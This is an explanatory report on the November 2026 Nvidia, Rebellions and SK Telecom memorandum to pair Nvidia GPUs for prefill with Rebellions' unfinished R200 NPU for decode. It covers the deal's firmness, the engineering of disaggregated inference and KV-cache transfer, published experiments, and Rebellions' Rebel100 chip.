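# The Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom partnership on Korean sovereign AI infrastructure

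## What the three companies agreed in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom signed a memorandum of understanding in Seoul to develop a computer system that would run AI on Korean and American processors together. Nvidia is the American company whose chips do most of the world's AI computing. Rebellions is a South Korean startup that designs AI chips, and it has yet to finish the R200, the chip planned for this system. SK Telecom is a South Korean telecommunications operator that also develops AI models and runs data centers, where the new systems would go. The companies expect the first systems to be ready in 2028.

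The companies present the plan as a contribution to "sovereign AI", a loose term for AI whose infrastructure, data or models a country controls. People disagree about how much control the term requires. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) supports the agreement partly because it wants Korean AI chips to move beyond research and into the systems that data centers around the world already buy, according to 世界新聞網's *Nvidia與SK電信等韓企簽MOU 未回應黃仁勳爭議*, a Chinese-language report on the ministry's press release.

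The three companies signed the memorandum at AI Day Seoul, a two-day event that Nvidia hosted in the south of the city. The memorandum is trilateral (The Korea Times, *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI*, 2026), so the ministry supports it but is not a party. The ministry sent Lee Do-kyu, who heads its information and communications policy office. The Newspim reporter 이 (2026), in *엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 묶어 SKT AI DC에...인프라 고도화 협력*, also lists as attendees Raymond Teh, head of Nvidia's Asia-Pacific business, SK Telecom's chief technology officer Jung Suk-geun and Rebellions' chief executive Park Sung-hyun.

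Nvidia provides the connecting technology and the system architecture, Rebellions develops the chip, and SK Telecom integrates the parts and operates the resulting system, according to 안, 박 and 권 (2026) in *SKT, 엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 결합⋯"소버린 AI 토큰 공급"(종합)*, written after a same-day media round table. Rebellions is to connect its R200 chip to Nvidia's hardware through NVLink Fusion, a program that opens Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip links to other companies' processors, and to build complete systems on MGX, Nvidia's modular standard for server and rack design. In these systems, Nvidia's chips would process the user's question and Rebellions' chips would generate the answer.

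The press release on Nvidia's American website is dated 8 November, while the Korean press and the ministry date the agreement to 9 November. The time difference probably accounts for this. The ceremony took place on the afternoon of the 9th, and 박 and 윤 (2026) had reported it in *엔비디아 손잡은 韓 기업들…AI 반도체·로봇·자율주행 협력 가속* by 16:11 Seoul time, when it was 23:11 on the 8th at Nvidia's headquarters in California.

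### Training, inference and the machines that do them

The November agreement concerns only inference, which means running a finished AI model to produce answers. Inference follows training, in which a developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are good. A developer trains a given model once or a few times, whereas inference continues for as long as anyone uses it.

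Training takes a great deal of computing power in one long effort. Inference consists of lighter calculations that a data center repeats day and night, so the electricity used for each answer directly affects the cost of running the service. According to 정 in *SKT, Arm·리벨리온과 AI 데이터센터 사업 협력...자체 솔루션 개발한다*, this is why the industry has become interested in chips made only for inference.

Providers measure the output of inference in tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and companies that sell access to a model usually charge for each token the customer sends and each token the model returns. The partners use "throughput" to mean the number of tokens a system can produce in a given time.

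Most AI training and inference runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), Nvidia's main product. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images on screens, which takes a vast number of small calculations that can run at the same time. AI models need the same kind of arithmetic, so GPUs suit them well. GPUs are still general-purpose parallel processors, and programmers can also use them for work such as weather simulation and film effects. The R200 is a neural processing unit (NPU), a more specialized chip. NPU designers leave out what AI calculations do not need, in the hope of getting more answers from the same electricity.

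정 compares running inference on a GPU to delivering parcels with a heavy truck, which works but is needlessly expensive. The comparison appeared in coverage of an earlier project, in which SK Telecom and Rebellions proposed running inference on NPUs managed by an ordinary processor. It is somewhat misleading when applied to the November plan, in which GPUs still do much of the inference. The partners evidently think that some stages of inference need what a GPU offers.

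The last basic term is the rack, the tall metal cabinet that holds a data center's servers along with their power supply, cooling and cabling. Racks long served mainly to house equipment, but in AI they have become closer to single computers because the largest models don't fit on one chip. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion*, one Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs with about 13.4 terabytes of fast memory between them, or about 186 gigabytes each. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. Holding it would take at least eleven of these GPUs, and they would have to exchange data quickly enough to work as one.

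Nvidia has since moved on to a newer rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 GPUs. The first of these reached Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026, according to the trade reporter 이 (2026) in *엔비디아, '베라 루빈' 시스템 공급 개시…AI 데이터센터 성능 극대화*. The phrase "rack-scale inference" in the November announcement refers to racks of this class. Rebellions is developing the R200 for models with trillions of parameters, so a chip that worked only by itself would be of little use to the company.

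### How firmly each party has committed itself

Nobody has built the system yet, and the agreement so far consists of statements about the future, some firmer than others. The firmest in Nvidia's press release is that Rebellions "will use" NVLink Fusion to connect its R200 chip to Nvidia's platform and will draw on MGX to develop its racks. But in the summary at the top of the release, Rebellions only "plans to adopt" NVLink Fusion. Both phrases describe the same action, and the weaker one is safer to rely on because the R200 is unfinished.

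SK Telecom "plans to deploy" the systems, according to both the summary and the body of the release. Some Korean coverage sounds more definite. For example, the Newspim report omits "plans to" and describes SK Telecom as building the system in its data centers. The difference matters little, because a Korean verb in the present tense can also express an intention.

A more telling difference concerns what SK Telecom would run on the machines. At the time, its chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, spoke of linking the company's data centers with its own model, A.X K2, and with the public services it develops under the national project "AI for All". 박 and 윤, drawing on the science ministry, give a more careful account. They report that SK Telecom will first install the system and check its performance and stability, and that it is considering whether to use it for A.X K2 and AI for All. The two accounts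 are compatible, but only the second mentions a test, and an operator would be unlikely to move a national service onto a new kind of machine before it had passed one.

The part of the release that sets out the agreement lists tasks only for Rebellions and SK Telecom. It includes no commitment by Nvidia to deliver a specific number of GPUs or to license its links on particular terms. Nvidia's role is known from its managers, who told reporters that the company will supply the technology for the connection.

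The collaboration "aims to support AI services tailored to Korea's language, industries and priorities", a goal that no signatory could breach. The science ministry expects the partnership to widen the uses of Korean chips and open foreign markets to Korean companies. The ministry also intends to extend its support to other Korean NPU makers and to help with testing, commercialization and export. Reports of the signing mention no budget for this support and no government promise to buy anything.

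The 2028 date is also an expectation, and the reports differ slightly on what should happen then. Hardwareluxx reports that the first systems should be ready for use in 2028, while Newspim reports that deployment of R200 systems should begin from 2028. A system can be ready well before an operator has tested it and put it into service, so Hardwareluxx's version allows for a later start of service than Newspim's. Neither report gives a month or quarter.

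The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, and its form, like its wording, suggests intent rather than a binding commitment. Companies usually sign such a memorandum to record what they plan to do together before they negotiate a contract. It does not normally oblige anyone to buy, deliver or pay, and a signatory can usually withdraw without owing damages. But clauses on confidentiality, on who bears which costs or on exclusive dealing are often binding, and a court will look at what the parties wrote, not the title they gave it.

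The agreement's text has not surfaced in public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has an expiry date or a clause that stops Rebellions from making a similar arrangement with one of Nvidia's competitors. Exclusivity on Nvidia's side seems unlikely, because the ministry wants other Korean NPU makers to cooperate with Nvidia too. One of them, FuriosaAI, took part in the startup forum that the ministry and Nvidia held at the same event. The ministry also has another American partner in this field, Nvidia's GPU rival AMD, and the agreement follows an earlier effort to connect Korean NPUs with AMD's products.

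In his speech at the ceremony, Lee Do-kyu said it was important for the memorandum to lead to visible results in the world market and not stop at a declaration.

SK Telecom and Rebellions had signed another memorandum seven months earlier, in April 2026, with the British chip designer Arm. As 정 reported, the three meant to put an Arm processor and a Rebellions NPU, the RebelCard, into one server. SK Telecom was to verify the server's performance and stability in its data center and was considering whether to run its model A.X K1 on it. The language is almost the same as in November, but the hardware was much further along. Arm and Rebellions had already demonstrated their chips working together in March, with an openly available OpenAI model, and Rebellions was due to release the RebelCard in the third quarter of that year. The November memorandum concerns a chip that is still in development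 and systems that are about two years away.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Almost none of the details a supply contract would state, such as quantities, prices, delivery dates and required performance, are public for the planned system. De Looper (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom sign NVLink Fusion MOU* that the specifications of the R200 chip were undisclosed two days after the signing, and no later disclosure had come to light by early December. The chip's memory, speed and power draw are therefore not publicly known. Hardwareluxx adds that the companies have not given the bandwidth of its NVLink connection, the rate at which it could exchange data with the other chips in the rack. This is a serious gap because the design has one kind of processor hand its work to another.

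The scale of the project is also unspecified. Reports of the signing give no number of chips or racks, and the published wording would cover anything from a single rack in a test room to a full hall. The reports also name no site beyond SK Telecom's AI data centers in general.

The companies have not disclosed a purchase price, a development budget or who pays if the R200 is late. At the same event, Nvidia did announce plans to invest in one Korean startup, Point2 Technology, and to put more money into three others, Motif Technologies, RLWRLD and Upstage. Rebellions is not on the list that The Korea Times printed. The memorandum could still involve a payment in either direction, but there is no public evidence of one.

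The companies have also left open which generation of Nvidia GPU they would pair with the R200. Vera Rubin racks were reaching customers in the summer of 2026, so a system for 2028 may well use a successor. The choice affects both the speed of the GPU half and the case for including the R200, which has to offer more as Nvidia's own chips get better at generating answers.

The partners also have not said how much they want to raise throughput and energy efficiency, or compared with what. Hardwareluxx points out that they offer no comparison with a GPU-only system, which SK Telecom could buy instead. Unless they name such a baseline before 2028, they could call almost any working system a success.

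## Why one answer might be split between two kinds of chip

A language model handles a request in two stages. It processes the whole prompt at once in prefill, then writes the answer token by token in decode. Newspim reported that the partners want to use Nvidia's GPUs for prefill and the R200 for decode. Engineers call this arrangement disaggregated inference.

Inside the model, every token becomes a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which multiplies the result by large tables of the model's weights. In the attention step, the layer computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. It compares each later token with the keys of the tokens before it and takes in the values of those that match best. A token draws only on what came before it, so its keys and values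 never change once the layer has computed them. The system stores them in memory, in the key-value (KV) cache.

Prefill fills this cache. The whole prompt is known from the start, so the processor can run all its tokens through each layer together. This also produces the first token of the answer. Decode then runs that token through every layer, using the cached keys and values of the earlier tokens, to produce the next token, and adds one more set of keys and values to the cache. A 500-token answer normally takes 499 such rounds, which must run one after another.

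### Calculations per byte

A processor must fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, so either its computing speed or its memory bandwidth limits how fast it works. Which one is the limit depends on the work's arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations per byte read from memory.

SK Telecom's own model makes a convenient example. According to SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters and uses 33 billion of them for any one token. At one byte each, those come to 33 GB, and each takes part in one multiplication and one addition. To write one token for one user, a processor must therefore read 33 GB and do 66 billion calculations, an intensity of two. Hadidi (2026), in *Should You Split Decode?*, lists Nvidia's Rubin GPU at 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit calculations and 19.2 terabytes of memory traffic per second, or about 910 calculations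 for every byte. At those speeds the reading takes 1.7 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 4 microseconds. (One Rubin GPU could not hold the whole model, but spreading it over several shortens both times equally.)

For a 32,000-token prompt, calculation takes longer than reading the weights. Together, the tokens need nearly all 688 GB of weights, but the processor can apply each weight to many tokens after fetching it once. At peak speeds, reading the weights takes 36 milliseconds and the 2.1 quadrillion calculations take 121. These estimates also leave out attention, so real times are longer, but they show why computing speed usually limits prefill and memory bandwidth usually limits decode.

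Measurements on Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, are consistent with this. In *HAWK*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and found that the GPU's matrix units were up to 93% busy in one typical prefill step but at most 36% busy in the same step during decode, while power draw hardly fell. In *HBM Is Not All You Need*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that about 97% of an A100's memory bandwidth was idle while it processed a 4,000-token prompt. By their figures, this memory, called HBM and made of stacked chips placed beside the processor, accounts for 18% of the manufacturing cost of an A100 and 45% of that of the newer B200. An operator who runs both stages on one kind of GPU therefore pays for more memory bandwidth than prefill uses and more computing power than decode uses.

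The standard remedy is batching, in which the processor works on many users' answers in each round. It reads each weight once per round and applies it to every user's newest token, so arithmetic intensity rises with the number of users. With an ordinary model and 8-bit weights, a Rubin GPU would reach the balance point at roughly 450 users.

Caches weaken this result, because users share the model's weights but each has a separate cache that the processor must read and hold in memory. Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026), in *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*, observed this on an A100 GPU running a small model, Llama 2 7B. With 32 simultaneous requests of 100 tokens in and 100 out, the GPU generated 2,144 tokens per second. With 1,600 in and 1,600 out, it generated 553. Caching all 32 of the longer requests in full would have taken room for 102,400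 tokens, but the GPU had room for 45,584, so some requests had to wait.

A.X K2 also gains less from batching because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In 60 of its 61 layers, the feed-forward step consists of 256 blocks of weights, called experts, plus one that every token uses. A small router picks 8 of the 256 for each token, so the model has 688 billion parameters but does only as much calculation per token as a much smaller one. But different tokens go to different experts, so a batch of 256 users needs nearly all of them, and each expert processes tokens from only about eight users. The Rubin GPU in the example would then spend 36 milliseconds reading weights and 1 millisecond calculating. Each token would take about a twelfth of the GPU time it takes with a single user, but memory bandwidth would still be the limit by a wide margin.

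This helps to explain why Rebellions is developing the R200 for large mixture-of-experts models. With these models, memory bandwidth still limits decode speed at batch sizes where computing power would start to limit an ordinary model. A chip with modest computing power is at a disadvantage once computing power becomes the limit. *SPAD* (2025), a simulation study, describes a decode-only chip 36% smaller than Nvidia's H100 that keeps 97% of the H100's decode speed on average, but falls behind at batches of 256 or more.

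### What has to travel between the chips

If one processor does the prefill and another the decode, the KV cache has to move between them. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cache holds 8 keys and 8 values per token in each of the model's 80 layers, and each key or value is 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, so a 32,000-token prompt produces a cache of about 10.5 GB.

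A.X K2 needs far less, although it is nearly ten times as large. It uses latent attention, which stores one compressed list of numbers per token and layer instead of separate keys and values. It also uses a small index to select the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions and ignores the rest. Hadidi puts the cache of a 61-layer model of this type, based on a design by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at 42.9 kilobytes per token in 8-bit numbers. A.X K2 has the same number of layers and uses DeepSeek's selection method. If it also stores the same amount per token, its cache for the same prompt would be about 1.4 GB. The table shows how long each cache would take to move at 900 GB per second, the one-way speed of a current NVLink connection, and at 50 GB per second, the speed of a fast ordinary network port.

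| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 32,000 tokens | At 900 GB/s | At 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, 16-bit | 327,680 bytes | 10.5 GB | 12 ms | 210 ms |
| A.X K2, 8-bit (estimate) | 42,900 bytes | 1.4 GB | 1.5 ms | 27 ms |

The handover happens once per request, and the user notices only a slightly longer wait before the answer starts. Even a 210-millisecond delay would be tolerable in most chat services.

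Mixture-of-experts models cause a second kind of traffic, which continues throughout the answer. An operator has to spread the experts over several chips. At every layer, the system sends a list of 7,168 numbers representing each token to the chips that hold its eight experts, then collects the results. In A.X K2 this takes 120 transfers for each token of the answer, two at each of 60 layers. If the numbers go out in 8 bits and come back in 16, as Hadidi assumes, and every expert is on another chip, each layer moves 8 × 7,168 × 3 bytes per token, or about 10.3 MB over all 60. After about 130 tokens of answer, the total expert traffic exceeds the size of the whole cache for a 32,000-token prompt.

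Suppose that eight chips share the decoding for 256 users, and each user gets a new token every 20 milliseconds. In each 20-millisecond round, every chip sends about 330 MB. That takes 6.6 milliseconds at 50 GB per second, a third of the time available, but less than 0.4 milliseconds at 900 GB per second. If the answers average 1,000 tokens, each chip receives new caches at only about 2.2 GB per second. The decode chips therefore need the faster network among themselves, and the link from the GPUs can be slower. Good software can run part of either transfer during calculation, but it has much less room to do so with an exchange that recurs 120 times per token.

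Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the matter, makes a similar point. In its comparison of groups of 4, 8 and 72 GPUs, the largest group performed best even though the speed of each link stayed the same. In Hadidi's model, when each fast network has only eight processors, the experts of one large model no longer fit inside a group, and traffic between groups delays decode. The links among the R200 chips in the Korean plan therefore matter at least as much as the link between an R200 and a GPU. Hardwareluxx reports that NVLink is to be used for both.

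Long prompts with very short answers are the exception. *PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined six million requests from AI agents, programs that work through a task in many small steps. About 30% of the answers were shorter than 100 tokens, and for those the cache may well be the larger load. The researchers also tested the handover between two data centers over a slow line of 20 gigabits per second (2.5 GB per second). Half the transfers finished within about a quarter of a second, but the slowest 1%, mostly requests with large caches, took almost 19 seconds or longer. To bridge such delays, the researchers had a few processors at the sending site begin the answer while the cache was still being sent.

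### From DistServe to processors of different makes

Engineers first separated the stages to stop them from slowing each other down. A GPU that serves many users at once is usually generating several answers when a new prompt arrives. If it processes the prompt immediately, the other answers stall. If it adds the prompt to the current batch, the whole batch slows down. *Nexus* (2025) reports measurements showing that the gap between tokens can then grow more than eightfold.

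Two research systems, DistServe and Splitwise, established the alternative of running prefill and decode on separate GPUs. *LLM Inference Serving* (2024), a survey, says DistServe chooses the best configuration for each stage. Where the network between servers is slow, DistServe keeps corresponding parts of the two stages inside one server. The Splitwise researchers studied how the stages behave on different generations of GPU, and their work already suggested using different hardware for each. Hadidi writes that separate groups of GPUs for prefill and decode are now standard industry practice. The Korean plan is unusual because the two groups use processors from different companies.

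The Chinese equipment maker ZTE tried this in 2025 with GPUs from two unnamed vendors. In *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 7B with prefill on the GPU with more computing power and decode on the one with more memory. Throughput rose by 17% in one test and 30% in another, but the baseline appears to have been a single GPU doing both jobs, so most of the gain may come from adding a second GPU. The experiment mainly shows that GPUs from two makers can share a request.

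Usami and colleagues compared an A100 with GroqRack, a system of 72 accelerator cards that hold the entire model in very fast on-chip memory. For a prompt of 1,600 tokens, the A100 produced its first token after 0.1 seconds and GroqRack after 4.1 seconds, largely because the GroqRack software fed in the prompt one token at a time. In decode, GroqRack took 3 milliseconds per token and the A100 took at least 12. But GroqRack could serve only one user at a time, and with more than four users the single A100 generated more tokens per second in total than the 72 cards. They calculated that using an A100 for prefill and GroqRack for decode would answer a single request faster than either alone, but they did not build this combination.

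Wei and colleagues built a system that uses two kinds of chip, but divided the work the opposite way from the Korean plan. Four accelerators from the American company Tenstorrent did the prefill, and one A100 did the decode. The Tenstorrent cards cost about $1,300 each and use GDDR, a cheaper and slower memory than HBM that is good enough for prefill. The team measured how many requests per second a system could serve while keeping at least 90% of them within set time limits. On three of four models, the mixed system served more requests than two A100s that split the stages between them, up to 3.2 times as many. With the smallest model and 512-token prompts, it served 24 requests per second, compared with 45.6 for the two A100s.

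The published experiment closest to the Korean design comes from South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Park and colleagues compared a system of eight A100s with a mixed system that used four A100s for prefill and four Tenstorrent cards for decode, again with Llama 3.1 70B. The mixed system generated 0.5% fewer tokens per second within the time limits on chat requests and 7.9% fewer on summaries of longer texts. But for the same power, it generated 26% more tokens in chat and 15% more in summarization.

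The A100s were 2.5 times as fast as the Tenstorrent cards in prefill but only 1.16 times as fast in decode, and the Tenstorrent cards drew less power. Splitting the work makes sense because the cards' disadvantage is much smaller in decode, which is a case of comparative advantage. Two teams could give nearly identical cards opposite jobs and both report success because the cards are cheap, and either stage can gain from cheap hardware if the operator buys enough of it. Neither result establishes that NPUs in general should be used for decode.

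Wang and colleagues' benchmarks for PDD compared systems from five unnamed chip vendors with a server of eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. One system reached 81% of the server's speed in prefill and 210% in decode, which is the profile the Korean plan needs. Another reached 42% in prefill and 56% in decode. The other three did worse in decode than in prefill, and one of them reached only 3.5% of the Nvidia server's decode speed. The team used different models for different chips, so the five systems can't be ranked precisely, but the differences are too large to ignore. These results don't establish whether the R200 suits decode, because that depends on the chip itself and its software.

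The energy savings also depend heavily on which GPU the NPU replaces. When Park and colleagues used H100s instead of A100s for decode in the GPU-only system, the mixed system's advantage in tokens per unit of power shrank to 4%. The H100 dates from 2022, and the R200 will compete with much newer GPUs. But the study's NPU, a $1,400 card with GDDR memory, is a poor stand-in for the R200, which is meant for far larger models. Another weakness is that the power figures cover the processor cores and on-chip memory but omit main memory, and that the researchers had to estimate the GPUs' share with a simulator.

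A decode chip can save only the energy that decode uses. In Hadidi's simulations, with fresh prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, prefill used 38% to 85% of the power. If prefill uses 60% and a new chip halves decode's power, the total falls by 20%. Much of the electricity in such a system would still go to Nvidia's GPUs.

Nobody has published a measurement of an Nvidia GPU working with an R200.

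### When splitting loses

A split system needs a complete copy of the model for each group of processors. At one byte per parameter, the second copy of A.X K2 takes up another 688 GB of fast memory. *Nexus* lists this among the main drawbacks of disaggregation, along with the hardware that sits idle whenever one stage has less work than the other.

The GPU finishes short prompts almost at once and then sits idle, and there is little interference for the split to remove. The split can also lose time on requests with very long prompts and very short answers, such as sorting a document into a category. Usami and colleagues calculated that on a network of 25 gigabits per second, moving the cache takes more time than faster decoding saves once the prompt is about 50 times as long as the answer. The threshold is much higher on a faster network.

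Models that reason at length before answering do a larger share of their work in decode. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) tested such models with equal-sized processor groups for prefill and decode. Performance was worse than without the split, and the prefill group was largely idle while requests piled up at the decode group. This matters for the Korean plan because A.X K2 has a similar "thinking" mode, which users can switch on or off for each request. A fixed number of R200s per GPU could suit one mode and not the other.

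Reusing caches has a similar effect. In a long conversation or programming session, most of each new prompt repeats the previous one, so a system that has kept the old cache needs to process only the new part. *PDD*, by Wang and colleagues, describes agent traffic in which the repeated part averages 90%. At that rate, a 64,000-token prompt needs prefill for only 6,400 tokens, while the answer takes as much decoding as before. GPUs are still useful for prefill, but an operator needs fewer of them.

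Reusing the old cache also requires choosing where to keep it. The R200 would add the answer's keys and values to its own copy as it writes. The GPU needs them for the user's next question, so the system must either send them back or recompute them. Keeping the older part of the cache on both chips reduces the traffic between them, by up to a factor of ten in the PDD researchers' estimate, but takes up memory that could have served other users.

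The number of R200s needed for each GPU therefore depends on the traffic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a GPU can process ten prompts per second and an R200 can finish two answers per second. The operator needs five R200s for each GPU, or ten if the answers double in length. In an all-GPU system, the operator can move GPUs from one stage to the other, but this is slow because each GPU must first finish its current requests and load a large model (*DualScale*, 2026). With two kinds of chip, GPUs can help with decode when the R200s are full, as Usami and colleagues suggest for their own combination, but a chip that is weak at prefill can do little for overloaded GPUs.

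The decode processor may also misread the cache, because chipmakers use different number formats and arrange the same numbers differently in memory. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Design Space and Best Practices for Heterogeneous LLM Inference*, warn that the usual transfer programs, including Nvidia's NIXL, move raw bytes and generally do not check what the bytes mean. If the receiving chip reads the bytes in a different format from the one they were written in, the transfer succeeds but the answer comes out wrong, and the transfer program reports no error.

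The experiments show that engineers can solve this with some effort. Tenstorrent's cards spread data in small tiles across eight memory channels, while a GPU uses one continuous range of addresses. Park and colleagues first set aside a continuous block on the cards to receive caches, but this block filled some channels and left others almost empty, and the system ran out of memory. Their final version rearranges the cache on the GPU and sends each part directly to the right channel. For a cache of about 2.5 GB, it was 25 times as fast as the simple route through the host computers' main memory, and took 0.4% longer than a transfer between two GPUs.

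Wei and colleagues also had to convert between number formats, because their Tenstorrent cards produced the cache in an 8-bit format that the A100 GPU could not use. They sent the cache unchanged and converted it on the GPU. A straightforward conversion took 72 milliseconds per request, and a specially written program took 1.5 milliseconds.

Both teams needed deep access to the chip's software. Park and colleagues chose Tenstorrent because they knew of no other NPU maker whose open software allowed the changes. One practical advantage of having Rebellions as a partner is that it can make such changes to its own chip. It will still have to deal with Nvidia's number formats. SK Telecom has prepared A.X K2 to run in NVFP4, an Nvidia 4-bit format, which lowers accuracy by less than one point compared with 8 bits. If the R200 cannot calculate in NVFP4, it would need a different version of the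 weights, possibly one twice as large.

### What scheduling software can do about it

Some of these losses depend on decisions software makes for each request. Nvidia released its program for this, Dynamo, as open-source software in 2025. Other programs, including the independent projects vLLM and SGLang, also support separate prefill and decode. Dynamo tracks which processors hold which caches and tries to send a returning user to one that already holds the cache from the earlier conversation. It can process a short prompt on the decode processor, which avoids the handover. A planning component monitors the load and adjusts the number of processors assigned to each stage.

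All of this is easier when every processor is a GPU. A short prompt can stay on an R200 only if the R200 can do prefill reasonably well. The planner could shift GPUs to decode, but it would gain little from shifting R200s to prefill. NIXL, the transfer program that Dynamo uses, does not convert between cache formats, so someone has to write and maintain the conversion between the GPU's format and the R200's.

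A scheduler also has to estimate how long the answer will be. Usami and colleagues propose sending a request to the mixed system only if faster decoding would save more time than moving the cache takes. The length of the prompt is known when the request arrives, but the length of the answer is hard to predict when a model can reason for thousands of tokens.

In their design study, Wang and colleagues recommend that an operator measure the prefill and decode processors separately to decide how many of each to buy. The operator should find the highest request rate at which the prefill processors still deliver the first token on time and the highest rate at which the decode processors still deliver the later tokens on time, then buy enough of each for the two rates to match. The researchers advise against relying on manufacturers' specifications, because a chip may be listed as supporting a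 number format but lack the software to use it well.

SK Telecom cannot take such measurements until it has working R200s, and by then Rebellions will have finalized the chip's design. Hadidi has estimated how such early commitments affect performance. When a simulated operator chose its hardware and divided the work before knowing which models it would run, it typically served 36% fewer requests per second than a well-matched system. Redistributing the work and resizing the groups on the same hardware reduced the shortfall to 9%. The simulation covered four classes of accelerator, but not the R200.

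Researchers are dividing the work more finely. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) argues for separating attention from the feed-forward step within both prefill and decode, which would give four groups of processors. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reports using this kind of split within decode on nearly 10,000 GPUs. Hadidi compared this kind of split with the simpler division between prefill and decode, giving each design the same power, and found no reliable advantage.

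## Rebellions and the processor it has yet to finish

Whether a split between GPUs and NPUs is worthwhile in SK Telecom's data centers depends largely on the R200, which nobody outside the project can test yet. An earlier Rebellions chip, the Rebel100, took about 15 months to go from its first public demonstration to its first reported large order. Its design, results and delays are the best available guide to the R200.

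Park Sung-hyun founded Rebellions in September 2020 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, after studying at MIT and working at Intel, SpaceX and Morgan Stanley, according to 박 (2025) in *엔비디아에 도전장 내민 토종 팹리스…“5년 내 같은 링에서 겨룰 것*. The telecom operator KT invested in 2022, the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2024 and Arm in 2025. The company's first data-center chip, ATOM, came out in 2023.

SK Telecom's chip affiliate, Sapeon Korea, merged with Rebellions in December 2024. The deal valued the combined company at about 1.3 trillion won and made SK Telecom and the memory maker SK hynix shareholders. By April 2026 three SK companies, SK Telecom, SK hynix and SK Square, were together the largest shareholder, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Why&Next]SK텔레콤-리벨리온 협력에 주목하는 이유* (2026). SK Telecom, the planned customer for the R200, is therefore also a part-owner of the company that designs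 it. Its stake gives it a reason to be patient if the chip is late or imperfect, which helps a startup. But its orders are weaker evidence of the chip's quality than an unrelated buyer's would be, especially as Rebellions plans to list its shares in 2027.

Rebellions spent 119.8 billion won on research and development in 2025, 3.7 times its revenue of 32 billion won, according to ZDNet Korea's *R&D 지표 가른 양산성 확보…장부 엇갈린 K-AI 반도체* (2026). That included prototypes, salaries and licensed circuit designs for Samsung's manufacturing process. In March 2026 the company raised another $400 million at a valuation of about $2.34 billion, which brought its total funding to roughly $850 million (Converge Digest's *Rebellions, Arm, and SK Telecom Partner on Sovereign AI*). The financial group Mirae Asset and the Korea National Growth Fund led the round. The new money would cover about five years of research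 and development at the 2025 rate, but the company must also pay for wafers and memory to produce chips in volume.

### Four chiplets in one package

The Rebel100 consists of four identical chiplets, small chips that work together in one package as a single large chip. Rebellions presented the design at ISSCC, a leading conference on chip design, in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026), each chiplet measures 320 square millimeters, and Samsung makes them in SF4X, a version of its 4-nanometer process. A manufacturing defect ruins less silicon on a small chip than on a large one, so more of each wafer is usable. But the four chiplets together take up considerably more silicon than Nvidia's H200, a GPU of similar speed.

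Each chiplet has its own 36 GB stack of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM. Together the stacks hold 144 GB and deliver 4.8 TB per second, according to the specifications in Rebellions' *Rebel100*. The package does up to 2,048 trillion calculations per second with 8-bit numbers and half as many with 16-bit numbers.

The chiplets exchange data over links that follow UCIe-Advanced, an industry standard for connections inside a package. Rebellions' white paper *Peta-Scale SoC for Massive AI Serving* (2025) gives the speed of each link as 1 TB per second, counting both directions, and the delay between chiplets as 11 nanoseconds. A core on one chiplet can directly read the memory attached to another, so a programmer can treat the package as one processor. But a chiplet can read its own memory stack at about 1.2 TB per second, faster than any one link can bring data from a neighbor, so good software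 keeps most of the data close to the cores that use it.

The Rebel100 draws up to 600 watts, but can briefly need twice that when many cores start at once. Rebellions therefore staggers their starts and has put extra capacitors in the package to steady the voltage. Rebellions' product brief *REBEL (RBLN-CR13)* (2024) listed the chip at 350 watts with almost the same memory. The power rating rose by 71% before the chip reached customers, which is a good reason to treat any early efficiency figure for the R200 with caution.

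Rebellions' software works with PyTorch, vLLM and Triton, open-source programs that many AI developers already use on GPUs. Park Sung-hyun told Hertz (2026), in *Exclusive CEO Interview*, that supporting them reduces the chip's performance by perhaps 5% to 10%. But customers need to know less about the hardware, which should also make a later move from the Rebel100 to the R200 easier.

### How fast it could write an answer

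Memory bandwidth usually limits decode, so the Rebel100's 4.8 TB per second sets a ceiling on its decode speed. Rebellions has published a measurement for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that can be compared with this ceiling.

Suppose that the chip serves one user, stores each of the model's 70 billion weights in one byte, and reads all of them once for every token. That makes 70 GB per token. The chip must also read the KV cache. Llama 3.3 has the same layout as Llama 3.1, so each token of context takes up 327,680 bytes at 16 bits per number. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and an answer of the same length, the context averages 3,000 tokens while the chip is writing, and the cache averages about 1 GB. If the memory always runs at full speed and the calculations take no extra time, the limit is

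4,800 GB per second ÷ (70 GB + 1 GB) ≈ 68 tokens per second.

Tom's Hardware reports that Rebellions itself measured 56.8 tokens per second under the same conditions, with one user and about 2,000 tokens each of input and output. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the number format. The weights can't have been in 16 bits, because the limit would then be 34 tokens per second. If they were in 8 bits, the chip reached 84% of its limit, which is very good. If they were in 4 bits, the limit would be about 133, and 56.8 would be mediocre.

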